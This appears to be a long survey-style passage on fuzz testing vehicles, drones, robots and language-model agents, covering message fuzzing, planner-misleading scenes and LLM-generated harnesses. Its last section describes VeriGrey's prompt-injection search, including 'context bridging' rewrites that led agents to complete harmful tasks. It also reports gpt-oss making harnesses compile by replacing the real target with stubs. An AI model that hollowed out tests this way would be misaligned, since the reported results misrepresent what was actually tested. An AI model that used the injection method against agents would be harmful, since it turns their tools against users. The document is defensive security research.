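Control units in a car exchange short frames over internal buses such as CAN. A CAN frame has an identifier and a few bytes of data, but nothing that proves who sent it. A fuzzer needs to know which bytes hold which value, and may also have to maintain counters and checksums that the manufacturer has added. The tester should record where on the network the fuzzer was connected, because gateways separate the buses. Gateways don't always stop an attacker, however. *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern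 Vehicles* (Jing, 2025) examined five real cars. On three of them, an attack that began in the entertainment system's browser used crafted messages to get past the gateway to the body control module, which typically controls functions such as door locks.

In ROS 2, each message topic accepts only one type of message, so the fuzzer in *RoboFuzz* (Kim and Kim, 2022) looks up the type of each field and makes only changes that fit it. It also inserts values that programmers often forget to handle, such as the largest possible integer, infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero). Random changes would rarely produce these values. For example, only one in 2,048 of the possible bit patterns in a 64-bit floating-point field represents NaN or infinity.

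### Valid messages that cause bad decisions

A NaN can pass through a safety limit that looks correct. *LLMSec-AV* gives the example of a steering controller that multiplies the position error by a constant, then replaces any result above the maximum with the maximum and any result below the minimum with the minimum. If the incoming position is NaN, the result is also NaN. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so neither limit applies and the steering receives NaN.

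Haque and colleagues found 2,274 validation checks in the Autoware driving software. Of these, 1,789 compared a value with a range or threshold, while only six tested whether a number was valid and 22 tested whether data was out of date. The counts don't measure how many checks are missing, since one check in the right place may protect several modules. But they suggest trying non-finite and old values early in testing.

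Old values are dangerous because a module that stops receiving messages may keep using the last one. Without a timestamp or a sign that the publisher is still running, the module has no way to distinguish an unchanged value from a failed sensor. If the invented delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and its last obstacle message is two seconds old, the robot has moved three metres since the message was sent. A fuzzer should therefore also delay, drop, repeat and reorder messages without changing their contents. How it should schedule messages depends on the module. RoboFuzz can send one destination and monitor the whole journey, or send a drone a steady stream of commands and alter one of them.

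Some faults need two valid messages in a particular order. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, describe several in the PX4 drone autopilot:

- **A new no-fly zone.** PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads it. If the operator later adds a zone across the route, PX4 does not reliably check the mission again, and the drone can fly into the zone.
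- **A new home altitude.** If the operator changes the home altitude during a flight, the drone keeps flying to the old target height but uses the new one to decide whether it has arrived. It may then circle the waypoint indefinitely.
- **A badly timed pause.** Two modules can disagree briefly about the drone's state. The drone then switches to its holding mode but continues towards the next waypoint.

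A tester could look for similar faults in the invented robot by entering the customer's code, cancelling the order and then requesting an unlock, with different delays between the three messages.

### Rules that detect unsafe behaviour

None of these faults would crash the autopilot, so the fuzzer needs a rule about the vehicle's behaviour to detect them. *RVFUZZER* (2019) looks for dangerous control settings that the software should have rejected. A single innocent-looking command from the ground station can set them. The fuzzer flies a simulated vehicle, compares its intended motion with its actual motion, and reports a failure when control becomes unstable. It assumes that moving a setting further in the same direction will not reduce the instability. This lets it find the edge of the safe range by repeatedly halving an interval, although it could miss an unstable value surrounded by safe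 ones. In eight days, it found 89 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, of which developers confirmed eight and patched seven.

Instability is a narrow definition of failure, since a drone can fly smoothly into a forbidden area. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, instead turned vehicle documentation into 56 formal policies. ArduPilot's rule for releasing a parachute looks like this:

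□ { Parachute = on → (Armed = true ∧ Mode ≠ FLIP/ACRO ∧ ALTₜ ≤ ALTₜ₋₁ ∧ ALTₜ > CHUTE_ALT_MIN) }

The square means "always", and ALTₜ is the altitude at time t. Whenever the parachute opens, the motors must be armed, the drone must not be in either of two acrobatic modes, it must not be climbing, and it must be above a minimum altitude.

The fuzzer calculates how far the vehicle is from breaking the policy. The distance is positive while the policy holds and negative once the vehicle violates it. If the policy's only condition were a minimum altitude of ten metres, opening the parachute at 40 metres would give a distance of 30, at 12 metres a distance of 2, and at 8 metres a distance of −2. The fuzzer favours changes that lower the distance, so it can make progress before it finds a violation. It also limits its search to the commands, settings and environmental conditions that affect the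 policy.

In 48 hours, it found 156 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, a third autopilot. Developers acknowledged 106 and had patched nine of them by the time the paper appeared. In one case, ArduPilot released the parachute while the drone was climbing, which made the drone crash. An attacker could trigger 77% of the violations by changing settings alone, but would first need access to those settings.

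This approach depends on people writing the right policies. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in calculations that the documentation may not mention. ArduPilot's helicopter and multicopter software has more than 4,000 settings and simulation variables and 164 commands, so the fuzzer guesses which inputs affect a calculation by looking for similar variable names. It found 87 bugs, including 79 that the policy-based fuzzer missed. About 53% caused memory overflows, 30% could make the vehicle crash into the ground and 17% took it off course. Developers were considering patches for 16 of the 87.

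RoboFuzz checks a robot's behaviour against rules from physics and product specifications. For example, a robot's position can't be infinite, a robot that changes position must have a non-zero speed, and a drone in take-off mode should not move sideways. The fuzzer can also send the same messages to a real robot and a simulated copy and compare how they behave. Because code coverage alone is a weak guide, it also favours inputs that produce conflicting readings from two sensors or bring a joint close to its limit. *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024) also uses the robot's run-time state to guide its fuzzer.

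Kim and Kim tested the internals of ROS 2 and four robot systems, including PX4 and a robot arm. They found 30 bugs, of which developers acknowledged 25 and fixed six. Thirteen of the bugs were in ROS 2 itself, so they could affect many other robots.

Faults found this way can damage hardware. *Breaking Bots Robustness Testing for ROS*, a presentation from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test message that made a simulated robot collide with itself. Months later, the same failure damaged a physical robot beyond repair.

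### The Autoware study

People had to connect each of these fuzzers to the software it tested. In August 2026, Haque and colleagues reported an attempt to have language models do this for Autoware. They began with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Across 185 packages, they found 786 message interfaces and 482 paths from an outside input to a safety-relevant output. They also found 1,375 decision rules, which are conditions that control actions such as stopping or yielding, and 1,161 of these were in planning software.

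The 482 paths are heuristic links between a package's inputs and outputs, and they don't prove that an attacker's data can travel between them. To choose what to test, the researchers scored each condition in the code from 0 to 11. They gave three points for terms related to vehicle movement, three for lying on one of the paths, two for a validation check, two for exposure to outside messages, and one for being in a safety-critical part of the system. They kept all 740 conditions that scored at least five.

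Two small open-weight models, Codestral 22B and gpt-oss 20B, each wrote two harnesses for every place. They wrote one from the relevant source code and the static analysis findings, and the other from only basic details of the target. When a harness failed to compile, the model received the compiler's error messages and had up to three rounds to repair it.

| | Codestral, with code | Codestral, without | gpt-oss, with code | gpt-oss, without | Total |
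|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harnesses written | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 | 2,960 |
| Compiled at first | 46 | 3 | 473 | 179 | 701 |
| Compiled after repair | 95 | 12 | 740 | 728 | 1,575 |
| Reached the fuzzer | 38 | 10 | 289 | 315 | 652 |
| Crashed | 14 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 37 |

Of the 2,259 harnesses that did not compile at first, 1,817 (80%) lacked a header file they needed or referred to a source file at the wrong location. These errors had little to do with the logic of the test. Autoware's modules depend on one another and on message types that the build process generates, and the models often got these dependencies wrong.

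When repairing harnesses, gpt-oss often got them to compile by removing Autoware from the test. If the model could not connect a harness to a real component, it deleted the reference and wrote a stub, a small substitute with the same interface. The compiler accepted this because it checks only whether the code is valid. Many of these harnesses then failed at linking, the step that joins the harness to the compiled Autoware code. Of the 740 repaired harnesses that gpt-oss wrote when given the source code, 451 never reached the fuzzer. Slightly more harnesses reached it when the model had not seen the code, because the model wrote simpler stubs that needed nothing from Autoware.

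All 37 crashes occurred in substitute code, and the study confirmed no weaknesses. In one crash, the fault was in a helper function that the model had written to smooth the vehicle's speed, and no Autoware function was running at the time.

This result is not evidence that Autoware is safe. The other 2,308 harnesses never reached the fuzzer, and most of the 615 that ran without crashing tested stubs. Each run lasted only 60 seconds instead of the planned 600. The study also relied on sanitizers, which detect memory errors and undefined operations, to recognise failures, so even with a perfect harness it could have missed a planner that chose the wrong action without causing such an error.

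A follow-up in September, *LLMSec-AV*, used the same two models and had the same difficulty. The harnesses for 173 of the 187 suspected weaknesses failed to compile. Thirteen of the other 14 harnesses ran for 15 minutes without a fault, and the last compiled too late to run. None of the suspected weaknesses was confirmed.

The models were much better at suggesting where to look. The best configuration flagged 76% of 46 places that Autoware's developers later fixed. Placing the same number of reports at random would have matched about 38%, because a report counted if it was within ten lines of the fix. Four conventional analysis tools together matched one of the 46. People would still have to sort through the reports that matched no fix, and the study did not establish how many of those are correct.

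### Checking that a harness runs the intended code

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) lists three common checks for a generated harness. It must call the target function, survive a trial run of 30 to 60 seconds without crashing through its own fault, and increase code coverage. A stub with the target's name could pass all three if the tester measures coverage over the whole harness. A tester should also do the following:

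1. **Inspect the build.** The target must come from the product's own compiled files, and the harness must not define a replacement for it.
2. **Stop at the target.** A debugger can pause the program at the suspicious line, which shows that the run reaches it.
3. **Follow an input.** Changing one field in the fuzzer's message should change the corresponding value at that line.
4. **Plant a fault.** If the tester adds a known error to a copy of the target, the harness should trigger it and the oracle should report it.
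5. **Trace every crash.** The record of running functions should include the target. The tester should then try to reproduce the crash by sending a message to the complete module.

The fourth check also tests the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run failed. If the tester makes the invented robot's planner ignore obstacles and the harness still reports success, that rule is too weak.

Reaching the target isn't always enough. *FuzzAgent* (2026) points out that a harness must also create realistic internal states, which depend on the order of its calls and how it uses the fuzzer's input. For example, a harness could call the robot's real planner with an empty map, and the planner might return before considering any obstacles.

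Stronger models can write useful harnesses when they have to test their own work. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to write harnesses for software libraries. Their system first analyzes how other programs use a library, including the required order of calls. After writing a harness, the system creates inputs meant to expose mistakes in the harness. It uses a debugger to check whether each input reaches the target, and a separate run to detect crashes and memory leaks.

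The system produced 42 bug reports across 23 open-source projects. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two as false alarms, and the other 11 were unresolved. The checks also caught 58 crashes caused by faulty harnesses, 14 of them in harnesses written by people. In an audit of 586 harnesses already in use, the system reported 53 with quality problems, and maintainers confirmed 45. Correcting the order of calls in one of these harnesses exposed a memory error that had been in the OpenSSL encryption library for more than 25 years.

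*Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach to repair, in which the system builds a harness in stages and can return to an earlier stage when something goes wrong. It found seven previously unreported bugs in 25 C projects. Neither study tested a robot, and an ordinary library is usually easier to build and start than a ROS 2 module that needs messages from several other modules.

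### Stronger models with a ready-made harness

*LLMSec-AV* recommends sending fuzzed messages to a live network of ROS 2 modules, which avoids extracting one function from its surroundings. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues took a similar approach with drones, writing a harness that starts a simulated PX4 or ArduPilot drone and communicates with it over MAVLink, as a ground station would. Language-model agents then wrote short Python tests using simple operations, such as uploading a mission or setting a no-fly zone, without having to connect anything to the autopilot's internal code.

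One agent, based on GPT-5.4, read the source code and suggested possible flaws. Static analysis helped by collecting the code each command affects, including code in modules that communicate only through messages. A second GPT-5.4 agent wrote and ran a test for each suggestion. A third agent, based on the smaller gpt-oss-120B, then read the flight log to decide whether the predicted failure had occurred.

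The agents proposed 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 that the simulator could not test properly because they involved hardware such as cameras or grippers. The log-reading agent rejected 46 of the remaining 193. Two human experts reviewed the other 147 and rejected 40 more. After the researchers merged two pairs of duplicates, 105 flaws remained. Of these, 57 involved poor handling of command inputs, such as accepting NaN as the radius of a no-fly zone, and 29 came from modules with inconsistent information about the drone's state. The total of 105 is based on the experts' review, so it isn't directly comparable with the number of bugs that developers acknowledged in the earlier studies.

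It is unclear how much of the large improvement over the Autoware results came from the stronger model, because the harness, the software under test and the definition of failure also differed. A small trial suggests that the code a model is given matters too. GPT-5.4 found the home-altitude flaw in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but neither it nor three other models found the flaw when given the full source files.

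Writing the tests was no longer the main obstacle. For 36 of 50 sampled flaw suggestions, the agent produced a valid, running test on its first attempt, and within three attempts it had done so for 46. Judging the results was less reliable. In a separate trial with 25 faulty flights and 25 normal ones, the log-reading agent detected 19 faulty flights and raised three false alarms. When it was not told which flaw to look for, it detected 18 but raised 11 false alarms. A tester who used this method on the invented robot should therefore keep the fixed rules about the hatch, closed roads and unexplained stops, and apply them to every run, even those the agent labels normal.

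## Searching for scenes that mislead the planner

A planner can make a bad decision even when every message and sensor reading is correct, so an attacker may only have to park a car, walk along a kerb or leave a box beside the road. To find these weaknesses, testers change the scene (the objects, other road users, weather and route) and leave the software and sensors untouched. They usually work in a simulator because some scenes end in a crash.

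### The search loop

Testers can't try every variation of a street scene, so they adapt the usual fuzzing loop. Each input is a scene, which the fuzzer runs in a simulator with the driving software in control. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the fuzzer saves the scene as a possible bug. Otherwise, it scores how close the vehicle came to breaking one. It then selects the scene where the vehicle came closest and mutates it, for example by moving a pedestrian or adding rain.

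A fuzzer can score each scene by the smallest distance between the car and another road user. If the car passes a cyclist at three metres in one scene and half a metre in another, the fuzzer keeps the second, where a slight change in the cyclist's path may cause a collision. AV-Fuzzer, a tool from 2020, uses a distance score to guide how it varies the speeds and manoeuvres of two nearby cars. A distance score does not help find failures that involve no other road user, such as a skid on a slippery bend.

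### DriveFuzz

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer that varies more of the scene and scores how well the vehicle drives. Each search begins with a route, sunny weather and no traffic. In each cycle, the fuzzer adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch, then tries several variations. It can change a road user's starting point, destination and speed. Some road users obey the traffic rules, some make a set series of manoeuvres, some head straight for their destination regardless of traffic, and some stand still. The fuzzer also varies eight aspects of the weather and light, including rain, fog and the height of the sun. The variation that produces the worst driving goes into the next cycle, so the scene gets harder with each cycle.

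Three kinds of event count as a failure: a collision, a traffic offence (speeding, crossing a lane marking illegally or running a red light), and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. To check these rules, the researchers caused each of five types of violation in 100 scenes. The rules missed four of the 500 violations, all lane crossings.

If the vehicle breaks no rule, the fuzzer calculates a score:

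score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

A, B and T are the numbers of simulation frames with hard acceleration, braking and turning. O is the number of frames in which the car turned more sharply than it steered, and U is the number in which it turned less sharply. The smallest distance to another road user is d, and c is a weight that the tester chooses. With c = 10, a run with two frames of hard braking and a smallest distance of five metres scores −4. If the distance is one metre, the score is −12, and the fuzzer ranks that scene above the first.

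The fuzzer found 17 new bugs in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a driving program supplied with the CARLA simulator) and three in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of the 33 by the time the paper appeared. One Autoware bug caused harm only because of how two stages interacted. The perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner ignored the car's size, so the corner of the bumper hit the obstacle during a turn. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, which led to collisions at junctions. It also stopped forever at stop signs, because it treated them as red lights and waited for green.

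Some of the 30 bugs in the driving systems are debatable. In four of them, the system failed to dodge a vehicle or pedestrian approaching from behind or from the side, but neither system had a feature for this.

The researchers ran the fuzzer on Autoware three times with the score and three times without it, for six hours each time. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and ten without. But the 19 came from only three bugs, one of which the starting scene had already exposed. The trial shows that the fuzzer finds more failures with the score, but not that it finds more distinct bugs.

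The fuzzer also reproduced all five types of crash that AV-Fuzzer had found. Kim and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of their 34 bugs, one of which was already known. They base this on AV-Fuzzer's source code, which shows that the tool varies only two cars and detects only collisions between vehicles.

### Which bugs an attacker could exploit

Kim and colleagues consider 28 of the 30 bugs exploitable by someone who controls only nearby objects or the places the vehicle goes. The other two depend on particular spots on a map. Eleven bugs need an object or another road user:

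- A car stopped on the pavement can make Behavior Agent stop indefinitely.
- An object less than about 50 centimetres high, placed near Autoware's path, can escape detection.
- The bumper bug needs an obstacle in the right place, within a range of 66 centimetres.

The remaining 17 depend on where the vehicle drives, for example around a sharp bend, over a slippery patch or on a road under a bridge. An attacker could exploit two of them by sending someone a map link to a destination that the vehicle cannot properly reach.

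These bugs differ in how useful they are to an attacker. One needs a downhill slope of more than 30 degrees, far steeper than an ordinary road. In the four collisions from behind or the side, the attacker might have to run into the car personally. Three others prevent Autoware from acting on traffic lights and signs, which would cause trouble even without an attacker. The researchers left tests on a real vehicle to future work.

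### Stopping without need

DriveFuzz's 60-second limit catches a vehicle that stays still, but not one that gives up a lane change and misses its turn. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that did not block the road. A remote operator's help made things worse. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner, but they could not confirm the cause.

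The PlanFuzz fuzzer expresses its rules about driving norms as "planning invariants". Each one specifies a driving situation, limits on the objects an attacker may add, and the decision the planner should keep. For example, the planner should continue along a lane when every added object is stationary and outside that lane. PlanFuzz first places objects at random, then moves any that break the limits to the nearest allowed position.

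The planner may output "go" in thousands of scenes without showing which one nearly produced a "stop", so closeness is hard to measure. PlanFuzz therefore uses information from inside the program. The tester marks the lines of code where the planner decides to stop or give up, and the tool works out which conditions lead there. During each run, it measures how far the program was from those lines and how much the numbers in each condition would have to change to reverse its result. In Apollo's lane check, the important number is the difference between the remaining gap and the car's width. Marking the code took an experienced researcher less than an hour.

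PlanFuzz found seven weaknesses in Apollo and two in Autoware. Besides the boxes that make a clear lane count as blocked, they include these:

- **Parked bicycles at a four-way stop.** Apollo waits for any vehicle or bicycle that reached the junction first. It includes bicycles up to five metres from the centre of a lane, even if they are parked off the road. Two of them are enough to defeat Apollo's time limits and keep the car waiting forever.
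- **A car following closely.** Apollo treats a vehicle behind it as occupying the next lane if the vehicle is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. A tailgater can therefore stop Apollo from changing lanes.
- **Boxes beside a wider road.** Autoware keeps 1.2 metres from obstacles, three times Apollo's margin, so boxes can stop it on a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide.

Only one of the nine looks like a simple programming mistake. The others come from cautious settings and rules, which are harder to fix because a smaller margin could bring the car too close to a real hazard. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed.

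The researchers checked all nine by hand and ran three in a simulator with the complete driving software, more than ten times each. In one test, Autoware stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. They then marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park and put a cardboard box and a bin beside it. A person drove a car with a LiDAR through the lane, and the researchers fed the recording to Autoware, which chose to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the weakness, although no real car stopped by itself.

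PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each weakness. Without the closeness measure it took 208 seconds, and without the step that corrects object positions it took 165. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine weaknesses in 24 hours. All these trials used starting scenes from which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so a search from new scenes could take much longer.

Newer tools look for other kinds of unnecessary stops. *SafePlanner* (2026) counts long stops as failures, including stops where the planner wrongly determines that a collision has happened. *STCLocker* (2025) searches for deadlocks in which several self-driving vehicles wait for one another.

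### One search step for the delivery robot

Suppose the invented delivery robot is 70 centimetres wide and uses a lane check like Apollo's, with a margin of 40 centimetres. It is on a pavement 140 centimetres wide. The saboteur puts one box on the grass to the left and another on the verge to the right. The saboteur must keep both boxes off the pavement, so the robot always has twice the width it needs.

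A box x centimetres outside the edge moves the planner's boundary inward by 40 − x centimetres, or not at all if x is 40 or more. The planner stops if the gap between the two boundaries is less than 70 centimetres. The score is the gap minus 70, and a negative score means that the robot stops. The tester starts with the left box 12 centimetres from the edge and the right box 35 centimetres from it, then tries four mutations:

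| Scene | Left box | Right box | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 cm | 35 cm | 107 cm | 37 |
| Right box further away | 12 cm | 50 cm | 112 cm | 42 |
| Right box closer | 12 cm | 15 cm | 87 cm | 17 |
| Left box at the edge | 0 cm | 35 cm | 95 cm | 25 |
| Right box lands on the pavement, so the fuzzer moves it back to the edge | 12 cm | 0 cm | 72 cm | 2 |

The robot keeps going in all five scenes, so the planner's output can't be used to choose between them, but the last scene has the best score. If the next mutation moves the left box to five centimetres from the edge, the gap falls to 140 − 35 − 40 = 65 centimetres, the score is −5, and the planner classifies the pavement as blocked.

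The tester then runs this scene with the complete robot software. If the robot stays still for more than 60 seconds while an independent camera shows 140 centimetres of clear pavement, it has broken the rule against stopping without cause. Finally, the tester checks the scene on the real robot, whose sensors may misjudge the position of a box by a few centimetres. An error of more than five centimetres could prevent the stop, so the tester should also try placing both boxes right at the edge.

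### Guiding the search with missed detections

PlanFuzz gives the planner the true positions of the objects. A fuzzer can instead look for ordinary objects that the perception software misses, then check whether missing them leads to a bad decision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) does this with Apollo 7.0. Its fuzzer adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns objects, or changes their speed. After each run, it compares Apollo's detections with the simulator's record of what was there.

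They tried two scores. One counts the neurons in the detection networks that a new scene activates for the first time. The other measures detection errors directly, as the average number of objects that Apollo misses. The first score mostly led to scenes with objects on the car's left, while the second led to scenes with objects spread around the car.

In the first 300 runs that used the camera and LiDAR together, Apollo typically detected vehicles in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. The researchers selected the most worrying scenes from all 1,200 five-second runs and let them continue for up to 45 seconds. Eleven ended badly, with eight collisions, one needless stop and two cars that reached the wrong place. One car hit a deer that Apollo never detected. In another scene, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds, then reliably for the last half-second,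 which was too late to stop.

More of the 1,200 scenes might have ended badly if all had continued. Every run used one of the two scores, so the results also don't show how many collisions a random search would have found. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems Through Blind-Spot Guided Fuzzing*, Moussa proposes a related search for scenes in which a bus or building hides someone from the sensors. Moussa reports over 50% more collisions of this kind in Apollo but gives no counts.

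### Driving models without a separate planner

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, so the tester has no planning conditions to inspect. Scene search still works, because it needs only the scene and the vehicle's behaviour. Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared five fuzzers on two such models, InterFuser and LMDrive, and on Autoware. LMDrive contains a large language model and takes driving instructions in ordinary language. All the fuzzers had the same starting scenes, the same failure rules and ten hours per run. The table shows the average number of violations per run after the removal of duplicates:

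| Fuzzer | InterFuser | LMDrive | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 85 | 54 | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 73.25 | 62.75 | 36 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 55 | 23 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 48.5 | 49.25 | 20.5 |
| SAMOTA | 26.75 | 34.5 | 17.5 |

TM-Fuzzer adds and removes traffic around the vehicle as it drives, while ScenarioFuzz uses a neural network to pick out risky scenes. DriveFuzz beat AV-Fuzzer on all three systems, but by much less than the comparison of source code had suggested. Autoware's figures are lower partly because the test used only one map and left out the red-light rule. The most common violation in all three systems was crossing a lane marking, which is often less serious than a collision.

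The rankings depended on the map and the starting scenes. TM-Fuzzer found an average of 54 violations in InterFuser on a map with simple single-lane roads and 116 on one with multi-lane roads. SAMOTA found ten violations in LMDrive from one set of 100 starting scenes and 50 from another set on the same map. Yang and colleagues conclude that some fuzzers are highly sensitive to their starting scenes. But the study's total of about 500 hours allows only one run of each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A tester choosing a fuzzer for the invented robot should try several maps and repeat each run.

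### Simulator errors and unrealistic scenes

A failure in simulation may be caused by a bug in the simulator. In one run of DriveFuzz, Autoware steered harder and harder away from a building, but the car crashed into it because CARLA did not apply the commands properly. In another, a CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as an open lane. A third CARLA bug occasionally produced inconsistent results. Yang and colleagues left one map out of their Autoware tests because an error in its road data could prevent Autoware from changing lanes or finding a route, which they might have mistaken for a fault in Autoware.

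Before reporting a bug, the tester should replay the scene several times, compare the software's commands with the vehicle's movement, and check the map. Missing equipment can also affect the results. Pham and colleagues had to test Apollo without its radar because the simulator did not support it, and a real car's radar might have detected the deer. Wan and colleagues used the same simulator, LGSVL, whose developers stopped maintaining it in 2022, so repeating either team's tests in a current simulator would take extra work.

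The scene may also be impossible or unfair. If a pedestrian appears one metre in front of a fast car, no planner could avoid the collision. DriveFuzz puts all road users in place before the car starts, keeps them a few metres apart, and limits other vehicles to about 20 miles per hour and pedestrians to 6. These limits also exclude an attack that someone could carry out, in which a pedestrian waits until the car is close and then jumps out.

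The tester can decide such cases by calculating whether the vehicle had room to stop. If the invented robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it covers 0.3 metres while reacting and 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.05 metres to stop. The robot has failed if it hits someone who stepped out two metres ahead, but hitting someone who stepped out half a metre ahead is little evidence of a fault in the planner, because the robot had no room to stop.

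Some methods give priority to likely scenes. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures while keeping the movements of other road users probable. This suits accident testing, but an attacker can deliberately create an improbable scene, such as two boxes placed exactly at the edges of a pavement. In a security test, the tester should ask whether the attacker in the threat model could create the scene.

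### Repeated versions of one fault

Once a fuzzer finds a fault, small changes to the scene often trigger it again, so a long list of failures may come from only a few faults. Researchers count distinct faults in different ways. Kim and colleagues replayed failures and traced their causes by hand. Wan and colleagues counted two weaknesses as different only if different decision branches in the code caused them. Yang and colleagues automatically treated two violations as duplicates if they were of the same type and happened within 30 metres and ten seconds of each other.

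The automatic rule is fast but can overcount or undercount faults. It counts one planning fault twice if the fault causes collisions at two distant junctions, and it may count two faults as one if both cause collisions at the same corner. A tester therefore can't treat the 85 violations in InterFuser as 85 faults, or compare them with the 30 bugs from DriveFuzz or the nine weaknesses from PlanFuzz. Tracing the causes is harder in an end-to-end model, which has no separate planning code to examine.

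For the invented robot, the tester could group the failures by the condition that made the planner stop. This might show that two hundred arrangements of boxes all trigger the same fault in the safety margin. Temporarily reducing the margin in a test copy would stop the fuzzer from finding that fault again, so it could search for others.

New versions of a failure scene are useful once developers have repaired the fault, because the repair may work only for the exact scene in the bug report. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the cause of a failure and uses a language model to propose versions with different road users, routes or weather. For a collision, it might keep the conflict between two paths but move the other car or add rain. Some of the new scenes don't reproduce the fault, partly because the simulator is unstable.

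## Testing language-model agents through the content they read

A rewritten sentence can mislead a language-model agent, much as a moved box can mislead a planner. Testers search for such sentences with the same loop of mutation and feedback they use on street scenes, but they need a different signal to guide the search.

### Why code coverage is a poor guide

In an ordinary program, each branch is a decision that a programmer wrote, so an input that reaches a new branch usually makes the program do something new. An agent's decisions come instead from its language model, and the surrounding code mostly passes text to the model and runs whichever tool the model names. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that can read a file or change it. The agent runs the same code in both cases, although the consequences are very different.

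The invented dispatcher would have this problem too. If one function receives the model's choice and calls the tool, a run that messages the customer and a run that unlocks the hatch for a stranger produce the same coverage of that function. After a few ordinary deliveries, a coverage-guided fuzzer would discard almost every new note because it reached no new code, even a note that nearly led the model to open the hatch.

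### How VeriGrey searches

VeriGrey, a tool by Zhang, Kang and their co-authors, uses an agent's sequence of tool calls as feedback. Its inputs are the agent, an ordinary user task and a list of harmful tasks an attacker might want done. It is meant for defenders, who can run their own agent as often as they like.

1. **Record the tools.** A small wrapper around each tool logs its name and arguments, then runs it as usual.
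2. **Try the first inputs.** VeriGrey puts each harmful task into a fixed template, places the text where the agent will read it, and stores the resulting tool sequence.
3. **Choose an input to alter.** An input earns one variation for using a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new overall sequence.
4. **Alter it.** A language model rewrites the text after seeing the harmful task, a guess at the user's task, the failed attempt and the tools the agent used.
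5. **Test again.** If the agent carries out the harmful task, VeriGrey saves the text as a vulnerability. If it doesn't but the tool sequence is new, the text joins the pool of inputs.

The loop repeats until the budget runs out. Each rewrite uses a strategy called context bridging, which presents the harmful task as a necessary part of the user's request. This helps because developers have trained many models to resist injection, and these models often ignore instructions unrelated to their task. The tool record also helps with the next rewrite by showing whether the agent ignored the text or tried to obey and failed.

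### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The researchers ran one test for each of its 97 user tasks, with a limit of 100 agent runs and an average of 8.7 harmful tasks to attempt. They measured the share of harmful tasks that the agent completed at least once:

| Model behind the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
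|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey scored 33 percentage points higher than the black-box fuzzer, which the researchers wrote themselves. Tool feedback explains only part of this gain, because the fuzzer also lacked context bridging, VeriGrey's rewriting strategy. Removing the feedback from VeriGrey lowered its score to 59.6%, while removing context bridging lowered it to 44.0%, so context bridging mattered more.

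Feedback helped most with hard tasks. Without it, success fell from 43.3% to 21.6% on hard tasks, but only from 88.1% to 79.1% on easy ones. Hard tasks usually need longer tool sequences, which a search that keeps new sequences tends to favour.

The feedback can also measure progress towards a particular harm. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, score each attack by how far the agent gets through a known sequence of harmful tool calls. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automatic method. Unlike VeriGrey, their method requires the tester to know the harmful sequence in advance.

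A weak attacker can make a defence look better than it is. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1, repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Limiting the agent to the tools its task needed cut VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%, with little effect on ordinary work. A trained injection detector cut it to 21.6%, but also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 85.0% to 50.4%.

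### A coding agent and a personal assistant

Zhang, Kang and their co-authors also tested Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. A user asked it to fix a bug and then run a security scan, and the attacker controlled the scanning tool. VeriGrey succeeded on nine of ten harmful tasks and the black-box fuzzer on six. Of the five hard tasks, which reached outside the project folder, VeriGrey succeeded on four and the fuzzer on one.

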